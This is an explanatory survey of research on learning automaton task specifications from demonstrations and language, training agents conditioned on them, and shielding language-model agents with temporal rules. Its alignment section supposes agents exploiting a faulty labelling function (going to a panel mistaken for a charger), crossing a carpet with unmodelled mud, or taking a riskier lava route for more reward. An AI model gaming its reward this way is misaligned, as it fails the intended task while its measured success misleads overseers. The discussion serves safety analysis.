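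A demonstration in another environment can help distinguish two candidate tasks if they would lead to different behaviour there. This approach suits decompositions, because one can learn each rule in an environment where it matters and then require all of them together. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and others suggest learning "always dry off before recharging" separately from a rule about hot regions and then combining the two. It is hard to know which environments to use, since a designer who has not thought of lava has no reason to include one that contains it.

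That suggestion comes from *L\*LM*, which Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and published in 2025. It adds a language model to DISS as a second source of labels. A person describes the task in ordinary language, and DISS contributes the labels guessed from the demonstrations. The learner then finds the two smallest DFAs consistent with the labels so far, picks a trace that only one of them accepts, and asks the model whether that trace is a positive example. The model can reason in writing but must finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the answer is "unsure", the learner asks about another trace.

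The researchers had the model answer only short questions because, when they asked it to write a DFA directly, the result had a seemingly random structure. With questions, the final DFA always fits the known examples, even if some of the model's answers are wrong.

They tested this on the same grid with the same two demonstrations, using Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from 2023. Each iteration of DISS allowed up to 32 questions. The description contained either all three rules or only the rules about charging and lava, with the drying rule marked as unknown. More questions generally led to lower energy. Many runs found exactly the right DFA, and others found one nearly indistinguishable from it on this map. Letting the model answer "unsure" also helped, since otherwise it tended to make up an answer.

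The demonstrations still mattered when the description contained all three rules, since DISS needed 5 to 15 iterations to find a good DFA. This was partly because the model was weak. In a published sample of its answers, it often checked only one rule before deciding. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on a task this simple, and the demonstrations would then matter mainly for rules that the description leaves out.

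Without questions, the method is just DISS, and those runs never reached an energy as low as the true task's before the iterations ran out. This is less encouraging than the earlier results on the same grid. The settings differed, since the adjustable weight in the *L\*LM* energy formula applies to size instead of surprise, and the gap in results suggests that success with two demonstrations depends on such choices.

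Language can supply the lava rule even on a map without lava, either through the description or through the model's general knowledge that lava is dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that a model that fills in common-sense rules may get an unusual task wrong. If a heat-proof robot were supposed to cross lava, the model's general knowledge would suggest the wrong rule, and only the description or a demonstration could correct it.

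### Other recent methods

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, avoid the planner by assuming that every demonstration succeeds. Their method builds a tree from the demonstrated traces and merges its nodes into a DFA, giving each transition a probability based on how often the demonstrators chose it. On five demonstrations of a similar charging task, it took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the method in Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues' *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. However, it would count a failed attempt, such as the one on the windy grid, as a success.

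The learned automaton also included a rule based on a coincidence in the demonstrations. In every demonstration that included a drying tile, the robot reached the charger one step later, so the automaton required that timing. Deleting blank tiles, as in the DISS experiments, would probably have prevented the error. With a setting that merged nodes more aggressively, the automaton required only that the robot reach a charger and placed no restriction on lava.

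Watanabe and colleagues prevent this by writing safety rules by hand and blocking any merge that would break them. The learned automaton then never accepts a trace that violates these rules, however few demonstrations there are. The method has no more information than DISS about a hazard that appears in neither the rules nor the demonstrations. For the charging grid, the handwritten rules forbid lava and forbid charging while wet, so little remained to learn except the goal of reaching a charger. Watanabe and colleagues also reused the learned task on new maps and with a robot that could move only diagonally, and the resulting plans satisfied the task.

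Sensors may also record events incorrectly. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, learn temporal logic formulas from traces labeled positive or negative, but allow for a limited number of wrong readings in each trace. Their method lists all the traces within that number of changes of each recorded trace, then tries to find a short formula that fits at least one trace from each list.

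On six standard patterns, the method recovered part of the true formula in five cases, more than the existing methods it was compared with. A partly recovered formula can still be far from the intended meaning. In a test with an air-conditioning system, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the cooling must be on at the next step. In three of four trials, the method instead learned that whenever the cooling is on, the room is occupied. A system that never turned on the cooling would satisfy that formula. DISS, by contrast, needs no labels and allows for actions that go wrong, but it assumes that the record of events is exact.

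## From a learned automaton to an agent that does the intended task

A learned set of DFAs describes a task, but an agent still needs a policy to carry it out. The planner in DISS can compute a policy for each candidate task, but it needs a complete model of the environment and has to start again for every new task. Yalcinkaya and colleagues instead train a single policy that takes the DFAs as an input, so a user can give it a new task at run time. This is a form of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the agent's actions depend on both a given goal and what it observes. Researchers in this area usually specify the goal as a target state, which cannot express order or memory, or in ordinary language, which is ambiguous.

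### How the policy reads a set of DFAs

A policy network needs an input of fixed length, but DFAs vary in number and size. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore use a graph neural network to convert them into an embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents the whole task. Each state becomes a node marked as initial, accepting or rejecting, and each transition becomes a node marked with the events that trigger it. Another node, called "AND", connects to the initial states of all the DFAs. The edges run in the opposite direction to the DFAs' transitions, so information about later requirements reaches the initial states and then the AND node. In each of eight rounds, the network replaces every node's numbers with a weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers, using learned weights. The AND node's final 32 numbers are the embedding.

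At each step, the policy combines this embedding with a vector for the current observation and picks an action. The labelling function maps the resulting environment state to an event. The program then moves each DFA's initial state along the transition for that event, minimizes the DFA and computes a new embedding. If the task is "orange, then green", visiting orange leaves a smaller DFA that requires only green. The policy needs no memory of its own because the embedding always describes what remains of the task.

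### Pre-training and results

The agent receives a reward of 1 when the DFAs accept, −1 when one of them enters a rejecting state that it cannot leave, and 0 if time runs out. Because this feedback is so rare, the policy barely learned when it had to learn the embedding and the environment together. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore train the graph network first, in an artificial environment with a single state. There the network selects an event directly and the DFAs update accordingly, so it can learn how DFAs work without also learning to navigate.

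There are infinitely many DFAs, and it isn't obvious which to train on. But every step from one state to another has the same form, in which the agent must reach an event that leads there and avoid the events that lead elsewhere. A path through a DFA is a chain of these steps, so the training tasks start as random chains. Random changes to their transitions then add shortcuts and loops. Each training task has up to five DFAs, with up to ten states each.

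Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested the method in two environments. Letterworld is a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each in two places, and a limit of 75 moves. In Zones, a simulated robot steers continuously among coloured circles. In Letterworld, policies with a pre-trained embedding completed over 95% of new tasks drawn from the training distribution. Freezing the embedding worked better than continuing to adjust it.

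The policies also handled other types of task. One that had trained only on sets of one-step tasks completed about 90% of tasks from the full distribution, which included long chains. Policies completed chains of ten events more than 90% of the time, although eight rounds carry information across only about four transitions. Presumably the later steps come into range as the agent completes the earlier ones. The main outside baseline was LTL2Action, which embeds temporal logic formulas instead of automata. Both methods succeeded every time on a class of ordering tasks that LTL2Action had trained on, although the DFA policy had not trained on that class specifically. Results were weaker in Zones, where the policy could handle ten DFAs at once if each was short but did worse on tasks of five or more steps, perhaps because it ran out of time.

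An alternative is to plan a path through the automaton and use a separate skill for each sub-goal. This can be suboptimal because the best way to reach one sub-goal may depend on the next. If the task is "orange, then green" and there are two orange squares, the planner heads for the nearer one even if it is much further from green. Planning this way can also make the agent fail the task. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, and can enter the right room only by a one-way conveyor belt. An agent that considers only "fetch a parcel" has to guess the room, so it succeeds at most half the time. A policy that takes the whole task as input avoids both problems.

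Abate and colleagues' method starts from temporal logic and builds an automaton's states only as the agent reaches them. On Letterworld tasks whose automata averaged 1,072 states, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 12% for LTL2Action. They did not test the DFA embeddings, so it is unclear which approach handles large tasks better.

### What "provably correct" means

An embedding could give two different tasks the same vector, and no policy could then tell them apart. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a distance between DFAs. For two DFAs *A* and *B*, it satisfies

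*d*(*A*, *B*) = maxₑ { |*R*(*A*, *e*) − *R*(*B*, *e*)| + γ *d*(*A*ₑ, *B*ₑ) },

where *e* ranges over events, *R* is the reward that an event brings, *A*ₑ is what remains of *A* after *e*, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Take "reach a charger" and "reach a charger, avoiding lava until then". The event "touched lava" brings 0 under the first and −1 under the second, so the distance between them is at least 1. The distance is zero exactly when two DFAs represent the same task.

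The paper proves three theorems:

1. If a learning algorithm is guaranteed to make only a limited number of clearly suboptimal moves in ordinary finite MDPs, a similar guarantee holds when the agent must also handle a finite set of DFA tasks.
2. Repeatedly applying the formula above converges to a unique distance with the required property.
3. An encoder that exactly maximizes the training objective gives two DFAs the same vector only if they represent the same task. The best policy that reads the vectors is therefore as good as the best policy that reads the DFAs, in any environment and with any labelling function.

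The limit in the first theorem is a polynomial in the number of tasks, and that number is very large. With twelve events, as in Letterworld, 3¹² = 531,441 tasks have just one state besides a permanent accepting and a permanent rejecting one. The third theorem assumes that the encoder has enough capacity and that training finds the exact maximum. Yalcinkaya and colleagues note that their training algorithm usually finds the optimum but is not guaranteed to. In their tests, the encoder never gave two different sampled DFAs the same vector, even for DFAs twice as large as those in training, and policies also learned better with the new embeddings. The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists, but training may not find it, because two tasks can have distinct vectors that are still close enough for a trained policy to confuse.

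The proofs also assume "plan DFAs", which never leave an accepting or rejecting state once they enter it. This excludes the pair of DFAs for the charging task, because the lava DFA starts in an accepting state and leaves it when the robot touches lava. One could rewrite the task as "reach a charger, and avoid lava until then", but this version ends at the charger and lets the robot touch lava afterwards. The output of the 2022 learner may therefore need changes before an agent of this kind can use it, and those changes can alter the task.

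### Dividing a task among agents

"Decomposition" has a different meaning in Lauffer's work on teams, where it refers to dividing a known task among several agents. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a task written as a reward machine and learns how best to divide it, but does not infer the task from behaviour. The method generates ten possible splits, trains one shared policy on all of them, and gradually favours the splits that work well. In all five test environments, it outperformed both a split fixed before training and a team in which every agent received the whole task. A later paper without Lauffer, *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025), uses the DFA embeddings to train teams that can take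 on new tasks at run time.

### An argument for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Learning a specification and then training an agent to follow it looks like a partial solution. The papers do not set out such an argument, but one can construct it from four premises:

1. The intended task can be written as a rule that accepts or rejects sequences of known events.
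2. Demonstrations single out that rule.
3. A person can check the learned rule.
4. The trained agent satisfies it.

If all four premises hold, the agent does the intended task. The second fails when two tasks lead to the same behaviour in the demonstrations, as when one task has a rule about lava, the other doesn't, and the map has no lava. The experiments on reading temporal logic cast doubt on the third. The first and fourth would matter even if learning and checking worked perfectly.

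### Can the intended task be written this way?

Many goals are a matter of degree. A yes-or-no rule cannot express them, but reward machines and some other formal specifications can. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe how signal temporal logic can assign a number to how strongly behaviour satisfies or violates a formula, but a designer still has to choose what to measure.

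People can also compare outcomes that they cannot easily score. *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Shah, 2026) presents a method that asks a user whether an example is acceptable and which of two examples is better. On the more complicated test DFAs, these comparisons reduced the number of yes-or-no questions needed. The target in those tests was still a DFA, so the preferences helped find the boundary between success and failure but did not make the final specification graded.

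A more serious problem arises when the alphabet lacks an event that matters to the task. Suppose a robot with muddy wheels can reach the charger by crossing a clean carpet or by going around it, and the alphabet has no event for mud. Both routes produce the same kinds of event, "plain floor" and "reached charger". If they produce the same trace, every DFA over that alphabet accepts both or rejects both. More demonstrations or a better learner cannot change this, because the traces don't record the difference.

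Training can then make the side effect more likely. The Letterworld agents discounted reward by a factor of 0.94 per step, so a guaranteed success was worth about 36% more if it came five steps sooner. With the same discount, a robot that could save five steps by crossing the carpet would earn more reward for doing so, with no penalty for the crossing.

A faulty labelling function causes similar trouble. If a camera sometimes mistakes a shiny panel for a charger, a person demonstrating the task may never go near the panel, but an agent that trains for thousands of episodes may find that going to the panel is the quickest way to earn the reward. The measured success rate would not reveal the problem if it relied on the same labelling function as the reward. Yalcinkaya and colleagues list the need for a labelling function as a limitation in the 2024 paper, and the 2026 paper on teams calls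 a fixed labelling function a "major drawback". Abate and colleagues leave unknown labelling functions to future work.

One reply is that a specification made of several DFAs is easy to extend. Someone who notices the mud can add the event "muddied carpet" and a two-state DFA that rejects any trace containing it. The old DFAs can ignore the new event, so nobody has to relearn them. Adding a DFA also can't make the specification accept a trace it previously rejected, a guarantee that adding a penalty to a learned reward doesn't provide.

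However, the new event needs a detector. The graph network also gives each event its own position in the input, so a trained agent cannot simply take on an event it has never seen and would probably need more training. Adding a new rule about existing events takes little extra work. In either case, someone first has to notice the omission, which may happen only after the robot has crossed the carpet.

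Another approach is to learn the events as well. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from robot recordings, including camera images and joint positions, with no hand-made labels. The method turns each observation into a vector, clusters similar vectors, and treats each cluster as a symbol. It then learns a state machine over these symbols and trains a second network to correct the machine's rough choice of action. With little training data, the method outperformed large end-to-end robot models by up to 27%.

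This removes the need to write the alphabet by hand but does not solve the mud problem. The clusters reflect differences that appear in the recordings, so a hazard that every demonstrator avoided may have no cluster. A language model later supplied names such as "Hold" from representative examples, so a person checking the machine would also have to check that the names fit. The learned machine also guides the robot's actions rather than defining which traces count as success. Methods like this may suggest events that a designer overlooked, but a person would still have to decide which events matter.

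### Does the trained agent satisfy the specification?

An agent trained with reinforcement learning may still fail some of its tasks, and its success rate can fall sharply on harder ones. In one environment with buttons and doors, the four-agent teams in the 2026 paper completed 75% of ordered-visit tasks with up to five states, the largest size used in training. With up to ten states, they completed 48%, or 28% when the tasks also included events to avoid.

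A single rate also doesn't show how the agent fails. Running out of time before reaching the charger and driving into lava both count as not satisfying the task, though driving into lava is much worse. The reward distinguishes them, but even an optimal policy may take the more dangerous route. Suppose that on a safer route the agent reaches the charger 80% of the time and otherwise runs out of time, while on a riskier route it reaches the charger 95% of the time and otherwise drives into lava. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is 0.80 for the safer route and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the riskier one. The optimal agent takes the riskier route, which also has the higher probability of satisfying the DFAs.

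A penalty larger than 3 for lava would reverse the choice. But then someone has to decide how bad lava is compared with an uncharged robot, which is the kind of trade-off a yes-or-no specification was supposed to avoid. The theorem about correct embeddings does not help, because the bold policy correctly solves the problem the agent was given.

The best reply is that a formal specification allows checks that an informal one does not. A program can run the DFAs alongside the agent and report a violation as soon as a DFA enters a rejecting state it cannot leave. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish using a specification to train a policy from verifying the policy afterwards. Model checking, one form of verification, explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or returns one that does not. A "shield" goes further and blocks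 actions that would break the rules before the agent takes them. These methods can give guarantees that training cannot, but only if the model of the environment and the labels are accurate. The guarantees also depend on the first premise, since a shield that only keeps the agent out of lava will not keep it out of mud.

### Specifications for language-model agents

Recent work applies the same ideas to agents built on language models, which act by calling tools such as a booking system. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that lets developers write rules about the order of calls, such as requiring authentication first, and enforces them while the model generates each call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) derives the rules from a written manual. A travel manual might require a distance check before any booking and forbid flights under 500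 kilometres. MENTOR's shield blocks any call that would leave no acceptable way to finish, and suggests a next step that makes progress. With the shield, small open models followed the manuals better than larger commercial models did without it.

The first premise remains the weak point. In Anand and colleagues' system, language models translate the manual into temporal logic and test the result on example traces. Agreement on those traces is evidence that the translation is right, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove every requirement correct. At run time, another language model converts the user's request and the tools' replies into formal events. This model is part of the labelling function, and its mistakes can lead the shield to enforce a correct rule based on false information about what happened.

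In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learn automata of 7 to 43 states from agents' own records in twelve public datasets. On the best dataset, features based on these automata ranked a failed run above a successful one about 94% of the time. But every state accepts, so the automata describe what agents tend to do, not what they should do. Each state also records only the most recent type of action, so it doesn't show whether the agent authenticated ten steps earlier.

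*PrefixGuard* (2026) combines a DFA learned from traces with separate temporal rules. On records from a retail task, five rules flagged 19 of 94 failed runs and 21 of 265 successful ones. Most failed runs therefore broke none of the rules, and some runs reached the right outcome in a way the rules forbid.

Lauffer also plans to work on agents of this kind. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* of July 2026, Lauffer described the coming job at Google DeepMind as "enforcing safety guarantees on LM agents" that act in the real world. The interview emphasizes interactions among several agents and how agents fail when others behave in unfamiliar ways. It does not mention automata or say how Lauffer plans to obtain the guarantees.
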